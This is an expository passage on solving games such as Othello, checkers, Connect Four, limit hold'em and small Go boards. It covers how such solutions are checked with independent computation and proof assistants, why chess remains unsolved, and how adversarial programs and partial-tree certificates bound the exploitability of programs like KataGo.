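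The Othello proof relies on a modified version of the program Edax. Edax's author, Richard Delorme, reviewed and approved the changes after John Kominek questioned in a forum thread whether they ruled out every oversight. Delorme also ran both versions on 37 test positions, and the modified one searched only about half a percent fewer positions.

Delorme's review is good evidence about the changes, but he was not an independent reviewer of the rest of Edax. He had tested its endgame solver on thousands of positions from human games, which makes a common bug unlikely, but a rare one is still possible. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen results from the proof were all correct, one could be 95% confident only that fewer than one in a thousand of all the results were wrong. Up to about 1.5 million of the 1.5 billion results could still be wrong.

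Cepheus has an advantage here because one program found its strategy and a separate one measured its exploitability. A bug in the 900 core-years of self-play could have produced a worse strategy, but the best-response calculation would still have measured that strategy accurately, as long as the calculation itself was correct. The version that Johanson and colleagues developed needs about 76 days on one processor, so repeating the measurement takes far less computation than repeating the solution.

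Small games with known answers, such as Kuhn poker, can test a solver's basic method. But Kuhn poker has no suits or public cards, so solving it does not test the code's shortcuts for handling them.

The results for the full game offer another test of the code. Cepheus guarantees the dealer at least 87.7 mbb/g and limits an opposing dealer to 89.7. If the first number were higher than the second, the code would have to contain an error. The correct order does not prove the code right, because it could have missed some profitable replies without reversing the two numbers.

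### Who has repeated the computations

Schaeffer and colleagues considered an independent computation the best way to check a database. Connect Four has the strongest record of independent checks. Allen used brute-force search and Allis used rules, which had little in common with it, and both found a win for the first player. Tromp and Böck later confirmed the result with two further methods. In Go, three different solvers have found that Black wins all 25 points on the 5×5 board.

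In checkers, the comparison with Dodgen and Trice covered positions with up to eight pieces, which are only about 1% of the positions in the final databases. The Alberta group twice offered to compare results with another team working on larger databases, but that team declined. In their paper on the databases, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether the tables were correct and hoped someone would repeat the work.

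The forward search from the opening is harder to check by comparing proofs, because two correct proofs can use different positions. The group compared its main lines with published human analysis and found mistakes only in the human work, but agreement with human analysis is weak evidence, given the history of the 100-year position.

Takizawa has published his programs and raw results for Othello, so others can check parts of the proof with a different program without repeating the whole computation. The group that built Cepheus also calculated its exploitability figure.

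### Solutions checked by a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. In *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, Hurd used a proof assistant called HOL4 to produce tables for all chess endings with up to four pieces and no pawns. He translated the laws of chess into logical definitions, and HOL4 proved that the tables followed from those definitions. Like Böck, he stored sets of positions as binary decision diagrams.

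HOL4 prevented at least one possible mistake, which was stopping a calculation too early. With a king, queen and rook against a lone king, the set of won positions stops growing after six moves. But a capture can leave a king and rook against a king, and that ending can take 16 moves to win. Hurd therefore had to continue the calculation to 16 moves before he could prove the six-move limit in HOL4.

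The tables took about five hours on a desktop computer of the time, at roughly 44,000 positions per second. At that speed, the checkers databases would take 29 years, and the positions in the Othello search would take more than a million years. Memory is also an obstacle, because the diagrams do not compress larger endings well enough.

It usually takes less work to prove once that a program is correct and then run it normally. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq*, a project from 2023, does this for retrograde analysis. Its theorems guarantee that the finished table lists exactly the won positions, with the right number of moves, and that all others are draws, provided the software storing the table works properly. The project's example is a small Roman game in which three hunters try to trap a bear. The project's author doubts that the current version could handle chess endings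 with more than four pieces.

A formal proof can also cover more boards than any search. In the square achievement game, two players take turns claiming cells on an n×n grid, and the first to hold all four corners of an upright square wins. *The square achievement game on n × n boards* (Reid, 2026) proves that the first player can force a win exactly when n is at least 5. One rule for choosing moves wins on every board from 6×6 upward. The proof assistant Lean checked this rule on each board up to 17×17 and on a 23×23 board. It also checked a proof that the 23×23 result carries over to all larger boards. The theorem covers the moves the rule chooses, so it certifies a particular strategy.

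Readers can check Reid's result without trusting the programs he used to find the rule. They need to check the few dozen lines that define the game and trust Lean's core and the compiler that runs the long calculations. The whole check takes about 17 minutes on a laptop. By contrast, an earlier search program for the same game contained an error that its author corrected in 2012.

In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), an ordinary program computes candidate equilibria for a trading card game from a table of win rates, and Lean checks them using exact fractions. A formally verified best-response program could check the poker program Cepheus similarly, but it would have to process more than 10^13 information sets.

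Hurd and Haworth thought proving a realistic table generator correct was too much work for anything less than critical infrastructure. AI has since made such proofs easier to write. Claude Opus 4.7 produced about 3,700 lines of Lean for *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026), with the paper's author guiding and reviewing the work. An AI system called Aristotle helped write the formal proof for *The transversal achievement game on a square grid* (2026). Lean rejects invalid steps regardless of who wrote them, but it does not check whether the definitions describe the game people actually play. For example, a valid formal proof that Black wins all 28 points on the 4×7 Go board could mislead someone who plays with superko if its definitions used a different repetition rule.

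## Why exact solutions stop at these sizes

Nobody has solved chess, no-limit hold'em or full-size Go, because the methods that solved smaller games would take far too long on them.

| Game | Size | Solution | Computing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 Go | 4 × 10^11 positions | weak | 2 billion search steps, about a minute and a half on 192 threads |
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 positions | strong | 47 hours on one core |
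| Limit hold'em | 3.2 × 10^14 information sets (1.4 × 10^13 after merging suits) | essentially solved | 1,579 passes over the whole game, 900 core-years |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 positions | weak | about 10^14 positions searched, plus 3.9 × 10^13 in databases |
| Othello | 10^28 positions | weak | 1.5 × 10^18 positions searched, about 1,300 core-years |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 positions | none | |
| No-limit hold'em, 200 big blinds each | 6.4 × 10^161 information sets (2.8 × 10^160 after merging suits) | none | |
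| 19×19 Go | 2 × 10^170 positions | none | |

### Counting the unsolved games

Counting the positions in a game takes far less work than solving it. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) describes how to count the legal positions on a 19×19 board exactly. The program fills the board one point at a time and groups partly filled boards that have the same edge. Two edges are the same if they have the same colours, the same stones still in need of a liberty and the same connections between those stones. Every board in a group can be completed in the same ways, so the program needs to store only the number of boards in each group.

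*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) describes a way to count betting histories without listing them. Within a betting round, a player's legal moves depend only on how much money they have left, how large a bet they face and whether they may check, so Johanson's program counted how many histories lead to each combination of these. It needed about 400 million counters and took nearly two days for the largest game.

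A solver cannot merge Go boards just because they have the same edge, since their scores can differ. It also cannot merge betting histories just because they leave the same amount of money, since they can suggest different things about the opponent's cards.

In *John's Chess Playground*, Tromp estimates that chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions. He reports in *On the number of chess positions* that he and Peter Österlund found 56,011 legal positions in a random sample of a million candidates. The 95% margin of error is less than 1%.

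### Testing the square-root rule

A weak solution of a game with N positions needs to examine about √N of them, by a rough argument. A proof tree fixes the moves of the side whose claim it proves. If both players' choices contribute equally to the variety of positions, this leaves about √N positions. Real searches examine more because they also try moves that turn out to be useless.

The last column of this table shows how much each search examined, as a multiple of √N. The Connect Four figure is for Allen's 1988 brute-force search, and the Go figures are for Sanko, the solver by Kharma and Schintke.

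| Game | Positions (N) | Positions or steps searched | Searched ÷ √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^9 | 2,800 |
| 5×5 Go | 4 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^9 | 3,200 |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | 10^14 | 4,500 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 15,000 |
| 5×6 Go | about 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 160,000 |
| 1×18 Go | at most 3.9 × 10^8 | 7.9 × 10^12 | at least 400 million |

Checkers and Othello both come out near 10^4, although Othello has 20 million times as many positions. Connect Four and 5×5 Go are not far below. The agreement is only approximate because the figure for the checkers search is a rough estimate and Sanko's steps include repeat visits to the same position.

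The formula for alpha-beta search does not explain this agreement. Takizawa estimates that Othello has about 10^58 possible games, assuming ten moves per position and 58 moves per game. Perfect alpha-beta pruning would reduce that to about 10^29 lines of play, which is more than the number of positions. The actual search was nearly 70 billion times smaller, which is possible only because many different games pass through the same positions.

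The two larger Go boards do not fit the square-root rule. Tromp and Farnebäck show that each added point multiplies the number of positions by about 2.98 on large boards, so under the rule the work would increase tenfold for about every four added points. Kharma and Schintke found that it increases tenfold for every two to three added points.

The 1×18 board, a single row of points, is more extreme. It took about five times as much work as the 5×6 board, which has 12 more points. Each point can be empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^18, or 387 million, arrangements of stones. Sanko needed 20,000 times that many search steps. Play on such boards consists mostly of captures and recaptures, so Sanko could rarely reuse a result under superko. On the 1×12 board, it made 1.53 billion search steps but examined only 163,000 distinct positions with their histories.

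### What the rule would mean for chess

For chess, the square-root rule with a multiplier of 10^4 gives

10^4 × √(4.8 × 10^44) ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 positions

or nearly 150 million times the Othello search. This assumes that chess needs about the same multiplier as checkers and Othello, and that a program can reuse a result however it reached the position. Chess has rules about repeated positions, so the second assumption is not entirely safe.

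If a chess solver also searched as fast as Edax, the program Takizawa used for Othello, it would examine about 36 million positions per second on a 3 GHz core. The search would take 190 billion years on one core, or 190,000 years on a million cores. If the cost of computing halved every two years, chess would become as cheap to solve as Othello was in 2023 after about 54 years.

The result depends heavily on the square-root assumption. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) reprints an older article that assumed the work grows in proportion to the number of positions. The older article calculated that a computer that solved checkers in a nanosecond would need 3,000 years for chess, using 10^40 as the number of chess positions. With Tromp's estimate, the same computer would need about 30 million years if the work grows in proportion to the number of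 positions, but 16 minutes under the square-root rule.

The estimate also depends on which positions are counted. The mathematician Gourion proved that fewer than 4 × 10^37 legal chess diagrams can arise without promotion, the replacement of a pawn that reaches the far side with a stronger piece. With that limit, the formula gives about 6 × 10^22 positions, roughly 3,500 times fewer than before. A proof must cover any promotion the opponent can reach, but it might need only a small share of the positions with promoted pieces.

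Takizawa suggests that chess may be the next major game to be weakly solved, but he thinks it might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. He also notes that solving Othello required far fewer positions than earlier research had predicted, so such forecasts can be too pessimistic.

### Structure that helped the solvers

Forced captures helped solve checkers because they quickly bring the game down to ten pieces, where the endgame databases take over. According to an older article reprinted by ChessBase, the checkers program Chinook searched 19 plies ahead and looked up endings with eight pieces, so it could regularly determine the result by about the fifth move. Chess programs of the time could not do this even at move 40. They had tables for only five pieces, and a chess game starts with 32.

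In chess, players can usually decline a capture, so many pieces can stay on the board for a long time. Promotion turns pawns into stronger pieces. Most pieces can reverse their moves, so a solver must handle repeated positions, and a game can last for thousands of moves.

Connect Four and Othello have neither problem, because every move fills a square and nobody removes a disc. Once an Othello board has 36 empty squares, the players can add at most 36 more discs.

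Go stones also fill the board, but captures clear parts of it again. This is less of a problem on small boards, where one player can often secure most of the board early. A solver that recognises safe stones can then stop long before the game would end.

Sanko takes this further when safe black stones enclose all the remaining regions and each region has at most 14 points. It treats each region as a separate small game and counts any capture of a black stone there as a win for White. Black's stones in these games are therefore permanent, so no position can recur and superko does not matter. On a set of test positions, this cut the number of search steps by a factor of 2.3 on average.

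On a 19×19 board, a safe group in one corner decides little about the rest, and fights in different areas can affect each other. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* describes a method that still lets solvers reuse some local results. It stores only the part of the board a winning strategy depends on, so the solver can apply that strategy wherever the same part recurs, even if the stones elsewhere are different. The method saves no additional work if the strategy depends on the whole board.

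In poker, suits are interchangeable and hands can be sorted by strength, which made it much easier to compress Cepheus's strategy and calculate a best response to it. No-limit hold'em uses the same cards, so merging suits also reduces its number of information sets by a factor of about 23.

Bet sizes are fixed in limit hold'em, so it has only 6,378 betting sequences that lead to a decision. In the no-limit game that the Annual Computer Poker Competition has used since 2010, players start with $20,000 and can bet almost any whole number of dollars, which produces about 10^151 betting sequences.

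Most of these information sets differ in ways that hardly matter. The competition's 2009 game also gave each player 200 big blinds, but the big blind was $2 instead of $100, so there were fewer bet sizes. That game has 1.4 × 10^48 information sets, compared with 6.4 × 10^161 in the later one. Johanson doubts that a program gains much from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the players have $20,000. A certificate for the full game still has to cover both bets, because an opponent can make either.

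Even the 2009 game would need 2.4 × 10^24 yottabytes of memory for standard CFR (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes). No-limit betting is manageable in a small enough game. Johanson proposed a version with 20 cards, two betting rounds and $20 for each player, which would need only 7 gigabytes.

### Why hidden information costs more

Limit hold'em has about 1,600 times fewer states than checkers, but researchers solved it more than seven years after checkers. Hidden cards prevent a solver from skipping most of the game's states.

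In checkers, once the solver has found a move that guarantees a draw, it can ignore the other moves from that position. The forward search covered about one position in five million, and the search for Othello covered about one in seven billion.

The solver for limit hold'em could not choose one move and discard the rest because, as the bluffing example showed, a good strategy may have to mix moves. The right mixture depends on how the opponent plays every hand they might hold. An action that looks useless on one pass may become useful on a later one, so CFR+ updates that action's regret on every pass.

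Running 1,579 iterations over 1.38 × 10^13 information sets takes about 2.2 × 10^16 updates. If the checkers solver had needed 1,579 passes over every position, it would have processed 8 × 10^23 positions, eight billion times as many as its forward search actually did.

Poker strategies are also harder to store. The checkers group stored a tree of only 10^7 positions because the program can reconstruct the rest by searching from the position on the board. A poker program cannot do this from the cards on the table and the betting so far, because the right strategy also depends on how each player would have played other hands earlier. Johanson calculated that a complete strategy for limit hold'em would take 33 terabytes to store at one byte per action.

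Checking the finished strategy requires another computation over the whole game. The best response can use any legal move with any hand, including moves no sensible player would make. A checkers proof also includes every legal reply, but it can stop once it establishes the required result. The poker calculation has to average over all possible deals, and small gains in many of them can add up to a large weakness.

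A game with hidden information can still take less computation to solve than a game without it. Limit hold'em took about 900 core-years and Othello about 1,300. But Othello has about 30 billion times as many positions as limit hold'em has states, so limit hold'em took far more computation relative to its size.

### What complexity theory proves

Complexity theory studies how quickly the work of solving a game grows as the game gets larger. For board games, the size is n on an n×n board, and the work is the time it takes to find the result from any given position.

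As Tromp and Farnebäck recount, David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser proved in 1980 that Go is PSPACE-hard. If Go could be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, then so could every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Three years later, J. M. Robson proved that Go with the basic ko rule is EXPTIME-complete, which means that a computer can solve it in exponential time and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in exponential time. Generalised versions of chess and checkers are also EXPTIME-complete.

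Mathematicians have proved that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast method in this sense. An EXPTIME-complete game is at least as hard as those problems, so it has no fast method either. The evidence for Othello is weaker, because its generalised version is PSPACE-complete and nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems lack fast methods.

The theorems for chess, checkers and Go describe how the work must grow as the board gets larger, but they don't set a minimum amount of work for any one board. Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so a complete table would give the result of any of them in a single lookup. Solving 8×8 chess would therefore not contradict the theorems.

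Hardness results concern arbitrary positions, whereas a weak solution only has to cover the opening position and what can follow from it. In Hex, for example, a short argument proves that the first player wins from an empty board of any size, although finding the winner from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete. No theorem rules out a proof for chess much shorter than the square-root rule suggests, but no known shortcut would provide one.

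### How far the limit has moved

Experts have underestimated how quickly solvers would improve. Bowling and colleagues quote Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who wrote in 1997 that it was "unlikely that we will ever be able" to solve full-scale poker. In 2013, Johanson calculated that standard CFR would need 523 terabytes of memory for limit hold'em, which he considered out of reach for conventional hardware. Less than two years later, the Alberta group, which included Johanson, announced its solution, which used under 11 terabytes.

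The largest solved poker game grew from about 4 million information sets in 2005 to 38 billion in 2012 and 13.8 trillion in 2014, a 3.5-million-fold increase in nine years. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have become only 23 times faster in that time, so most of the progress came from better algorithms and larger clusters.

Go shows a similar pattern. On the 3×7 board, Kharma and Schintke's rule for reusing proofs reduced the number of search steps by a factor of about 6,000. On 3×9, using 192 threads instead of one made the program 42 times faster. Sanko also uses a simple statistical model, trained on its own earlier proofs, to estimate who is winning and decide where to search first. This reduced the search by a factor of 4.7 compared with treating all new positions alike. The model cannot make a proof wrong, because it affects only the order of the search.

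Lance Fortnow recalls on his blog Computational Complexity that an Othello program he and a friend wrote in the 1980s could play perfectly from 14 moves before the end. Takizawa's proof required exact results for positions with 36 squares empty. In checkers, the Alberta group took seven years to complete its first eight-piece databases, finishing in 1996, but only a month to recompute them in 2001.

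In Connect Four, a slightly larger board can take far more time and memory to solve. The 7×6 board has 65 times as many positions as 6×6, and Böck needed about 21 times as long and four times as much memory to produce its table. A 7×7 board has 162 trillion positions, 36 times as many as 7×6, and his program took almost two days just to count them. Weak solutions exist for larger boards, and a solver by Christophe Steininger covers those whose width and height add up to 16, such as 8×8.

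The games that researchers solved in 2025 and 2026 are mostly small or have only one player:

- Kharma and Schintke found the first values under positional superko for 23 Go boards besides 5×5. Eleven of these had not been solved under any rules, but none has more than 30 points.
- *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) covers a game with 15.8 million different starting deals. The solver took 92 minutes on 20 cores to find the result of every deal. It can find a perfect move in about 0.4 milliseconds, so there is little reason to store a table.
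- *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) solves a smaller version of the number puzzle 2048. There is no opponent, so the solution says nothing about exploitability.

In *Solving Konane Using Proof-Number Search and Extensions*, Siefke (2025) set out to weakly solve Konane (Hawaiian checkers) on every board up to 8×8. Researchers had previously solved only some of the smaller boards.

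## Bounds for games too large to solve

Full-size Go, no-limit hold'em and Stratego are too large for anyone to calculate an exact best response to a strong program. Researchers can still build an opponent that beats the program, and that opponent's average winnings give a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Upper bounds are harder to get, but researchers can sometimes find them without solving the whole game.

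### Attackers that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself, whereas the attackers played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could also query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

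One attacker, trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result and trained a new attacker.

The new attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group and then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the unprotected version, it won 72% of games even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

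Nobody knows the value of full-size Go, but it cancels out if the players alternate colours. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an attacker that wins 95.7% of such games against KataGo averages 0.957 − 0.043 = 0.914. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least 0.91, compared with 1 for a program that always resigns.

A 72% win rate against KataGo gives a lower bound of only 0.44 on its exploitability. A different attacker might have won more, so this bound does not show that searching further made KataGo less exploitable.

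The attackers lose at Go even to amateurs, so no one would have guessed from ordinary matches that they could beat a program stronger than any professional. Human experts have also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses for KataGo, and new attackers beat all of them.

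From December 2022, KataGo's developers trained it to defend against the ring attack by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the attack. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that beat it.

One of these uses a different trick, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a position where it needs to capture one stone back. Superko forbids that capture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves superko forbids.

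For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but it was still vulnerable to the last attacker and to a new one that had never played the intermediate versions.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
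|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |

The new attacker in the last row used less than 5% as much computing as the version it beat. The 42% in the row above does not put a lower bound above zero on exploitability, because an attacker that alternates colours and wins fewer than half its games loses on average. The 81% cannot supply the missing bound, because KataGo plays a different strategy when it searches 65,536 positions per move instead of 512.

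The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. Ring attacks beat this version too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake.

### A human win with two extra stones

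In September 2026, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, had beaten KataGo in a three-game series in July. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, but the players did not start on equal terms.

According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap, which put him about 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. He had five hours for the game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to another report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

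Go with a two-stone handicap has a different value from an even game. If Black can force a win with that handicap, every White strategy has zero exploitability when only wins and losses count, as is true for the second player in Connect Four. Shin's victories therefore do not give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

The winning margins don't give a bound either. Shin won his two games by 4.5 and 11.5 points. If the handicap is worth about 18 points, KataGo did better than the value of the game in both losses. The match does show that the best human player can sometimes keep enough of a large lead to win.

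### Local best response in no-limit poker

In 2017, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced a less compute-intensive way to find weaknesses in programs for no-limit hold'em. Their attacker, local best response, needs no training. It uses the program's strategy and earlier bets to calculate how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then looks one move ahead and assumes that nobody will bet again after that.

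Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the attacker can check or bet 10. It calculates that it has a 30% chance of winning if neither player bets again, so checking is worth 3 chips. It also calculates that the program would fold to a bet 60% of the time, and that the attacker would win 15% of the hands in which the program calls. Betting is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.15 × 20 − 0.85 × 10) = 3.8 chips

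so the attacker bets.

The assumption about later betting is usually wrong, so the attacker can misjudge its moves. But it plays those moves against the real program, and its average winnings are therefore still a valid lower bound, apart from sampling error. The bound may be too low because the attacker can miss a plan that needs several bets to work.

Wang and colleagues note that this kind of search relies on knowledge specific to poker and does not work for Go. In poker, an attacker can estimate a hand's value by assuming there is no more betting, but the value of a Go position depends on the moves still to come.

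### What a Stratego champion's losses show

In Stratego, each player commands an army whose ranks the opponent cannot see. The program Ataraxos beat a Stratego champion with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, call its play "vastly superhuman" and put the cost at a few thousand dollars.

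If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the champion averaged (1 − 15)/20 = −0.7 per game. If each player moves first in half the games, the game's value is 0, and this result would put a lower bound of −0.7 on Ataraxos's exploitability. Exploitability cannot be negative, so the match provides no information about it.

If we treat the champion's play as a fixed strategy, the match result puts its exploitability at no less than about 0.7, with a margin of error of roughly 0.25.

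Ataraxos could still be hard to exploit. But KataGo also had an excellent record against human players before anyone trained an attacker against it, and KataGo turned out to have a serious weakness.

### Upper bounds from part of a game tree

*Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) shows how to prove an upper bound without examining the whole game.

Their method explores part of the game tree and gives each unexplored part two values, the worst and best results the first player could get there. These bounds can come directly from the rules. In poker, for example, nobody can lose more chips than they have.

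The program then solves two versions of the explored part. The pessimistic version, with value a, gives the first player the worst possible result whenever play enters an unexplored part. The optimistic version, with value b, gives the first player the best possible result instead. The certificate consists of the explored part, the first player's strategy from the pessimistic version and the second player's strategy from the optimistic version.

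If the first player uses the pessimistic strategy in the real game, they get at least a on average, even if the opponent makes moves that nobody has examined. This is because the program has accounted exactly for results in the explored part, and the real result in any unexplored part is at least as good for the first player as the pessimistic value. By the same argument, the second player's strategy holds the first player to at most b on average.

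The game value v lies between a and b. Adding the players' shortfalls cancels v, as it did with the two bounds for Cepheus, so the two exploitabilities sum to at most b − a.

Here is a small case. The first player chooses Left or Right, and the second player sees the choice.

- After Left, both players secretly choose heads or tails. The first player wins 3 if both choose heads, 1 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. Each player's best strategy is to choose heads a quarter of the time, which gives the first player an average of 3/4.
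- Right leads to a long game that nobody has explored. The rules limit the first player's result to between −1 and 1.

In the pessimistic version, Right is worth −1, so the first player chooses Left and a = 3/4. In the optimistic version, Right is worth 1, so b = 1. The two exploitabilities therefore add up to at most 1/4.

Now suppose the program explores Right one move further and finds a reply after which the first player cannot win more than 1/2. The second player can choose that reply, so Right is worth at most 1/2 to the first player. Left is now the better choice in both versions, so a = b = 3/4.

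| Explored part | a | b | Limit on the two exploitabilities together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Left, and one reply to Right | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

Both strategies are now perfect from the start of the game. After Right and that reply, the second player can make any legal moves, however bad, because the first player would still have done better with Left. Showing this doesn't require knowing the value of any position in the long game.

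Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm chooses where to explore next by having each player follow the strategy they would use if the unexplored parts favoured them. It then explores any unexplored positions that these strategies reach. In the example, the first player would hope for a result of 1 and choose Right, so the algorithm explores there. If the strategies reach no unexplored positions, the certificate is exact.

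### How large the certificates are

Zhang and Sandholm computed exact certificates for several test games, including Goofspiel and Leduc poker. In Goofspiel, players bid numbered cards for prizes. They normally learn who won each prize but not what the opponent bid. In the version without hidden information, they see every bid. Leduc poker is a small poker game with one private card per player and one public card.

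The table gives the results for the largest version of each game. The last column shows how much of each game was left after removing positions the certificate did not need.

| Game | Positions in the tree | Explored | Needed for the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel without hidden information, 6 cards | 2.0 million | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 2.0 million | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel with prizes in random order, 5 cards | 8.5 million | 21.7% | 16.3% |
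| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3.6 million | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Certificates are larger when the players have hidden information, and larger still when the game involves chance. Within each type of game, the share of the game explored fell as the game grew. In ordinary Goofspiel, it fell from 27.5% with four cards to 13.3% with six.

This version of Leduc poker allows any number of raises, so its full tree is infinite. The size in the table counts only positions with at most 12 raises in a row. The algorithm solved the infinite game exactly without exploring beyond that point, and its certificate covers opponents who keep raising.

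The test games are tiny compared with full poker. Even 3% of the states in limit hold'em would be around 10^16. Other researchers have proved error bounds for strategies computed on simplified versions of a game, but Zhang and Sandholm note that these methods do not scale to games as large as no-limit hold'em.

### Certificates from playing a simulator

Sometimes the rules are available only through a simulator, and nobody knows the exact probabilities of its chance events. Zhang and Sandholm (2020) extended the method to this case in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*. Their program plays both sides of the game repeatedly and estimates the probabilities from the outcomes.

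It also widens the optimistic and pessimistic values to allow for errors in those estimates. For a game whose only chance event is the toss of a coin that may be biased, the formula gives an allowance of about 3.2% of the range of possible results after 10,000 games and 0.4% after a million. The probability that the resulting certificate's bounds are wrong after t games is at most 2/t², or two in a million after 1,000 games.

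The games only reveal the tree and its chance probabilities. The upper bound comes from calculating what every possible opponent could do with that information.

In tests on four-card Goofspiel and 13-rank Leduc poker, the program found useful bounds after fewer games than the game tree has positions. Bounds counted as useful if the gap b − a was smaller than the difference between the best and worst possible results, which is a low bar.

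### Games without a small certificate

Some games have no small certificate of this kind. Zhang and Sandholm give the example of matching pennies played over many rounds. In each round, both players choose heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices match. The second player learns the first player's choice after every round, but the first player never learns the second player's.

Each round has four combinations of choices, so a 20-round game can end in 4^20, or about a trillion, ways. The first player has to stay close to random throughout, so nearly all sequences of choices can occur. If a certificate leaves many of them unexplored, its optimistic values are calculated as if the second player wins every remaining round there, and the limit on exploitability becomes too loose. The certificate must include almost the whole game tree to give a tight limit.

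Yet this game has a simple perfect strategy. The first player can toss a fair coin in every round and will win half of the rounds on average, whatever the second player does. This proves, without any search of the game tree, that the strategy has zero exploitability for any number of rounds. Zhang and Sandholm's theorem therefore rules out small certificates made from part of a game tree, but not short proofs of other kinds. Similarly, one parity argument in Allis's rules for Connect Four covers billions of orders of play.

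Even when a small certificate exists, a program may not find it quickly. In another of their examples, the first player enters a string of n bits and wins if it matches a secret target. Otherwise the second player decides who wins. A certificate needs only the moves that spell out the target, about 50 of them if n = 50. But a program with no hint about the target may have to try around 2^50 (about 10^15) strings. The checkers group eased the same difficulty by using the expert line of play to guide their program's search.

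### Proof trees and endgame tables

Checkers and Othello have no hidden information or chance, and their proof trees are certificates of this kind. When alpha-beta search skips a position, it in effect allows that position any value from a loss to a win. Zhang and Sandholm point out that with perfect move ordering, the small share of positions the search visits forms an exact certificate.

In the earlier example with first moves A, B and C, alpha-beta search read five of the nine results. If the four unread results are all losses for the first player, A still gives a draw. If they are all wins for the first player, the second player can still win after B and draw after C. The game is a draw in both cases, so a = b.

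An endgame table is exact too, but it guarantees perfect play only from the positions it contains. Suppose a checkers program plays perfectly once ten pieces are left and badly before that. An opponent who knows the program can steer it into a ten-piece position that the table lists as lost for the program. The program then loses every game, so its exploitability is 1, even though it never makes a mistake while using the table.

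The Alberta group used a forward search to connect its tables to the opening. Without that search, the value of the starting position could still have been anything from a loss to a win.

### Whether solving is the only way

These examples show that a strategy can be certified without solving the game, if "solving" means finding the value of every position. The same is true if it means finding perfect play. The Alberta group calculated that their 2012 program CFR-BR could lose at most 37 mbb/g (thousandths of a big blind per game) on average to any opponent, more than two years before they announced that they had essentially solved limit hold'em.

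As the bounds a and b tighten, certifying strategies gets closer to solving the game. If a certificate shows that both players' strategies have zero exploitability, then a and b both equal the value of the game, and each player has a perfect strategy. The game is then weakly solved, provided the players can follow these strategies with reasonable resources. A small gap between a and b gives an approximate solution.

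A certificate must cover every strategy the opponent could use. This can be done by calculating an exact best response, by bounding the parts of the game left out of the calculation, or by a general argument such as the one for coin tossing. Training another attacker does none of these. For KataGo on a full-size board, nobody has proved an upper bound below 100% on an opponent's win rate.
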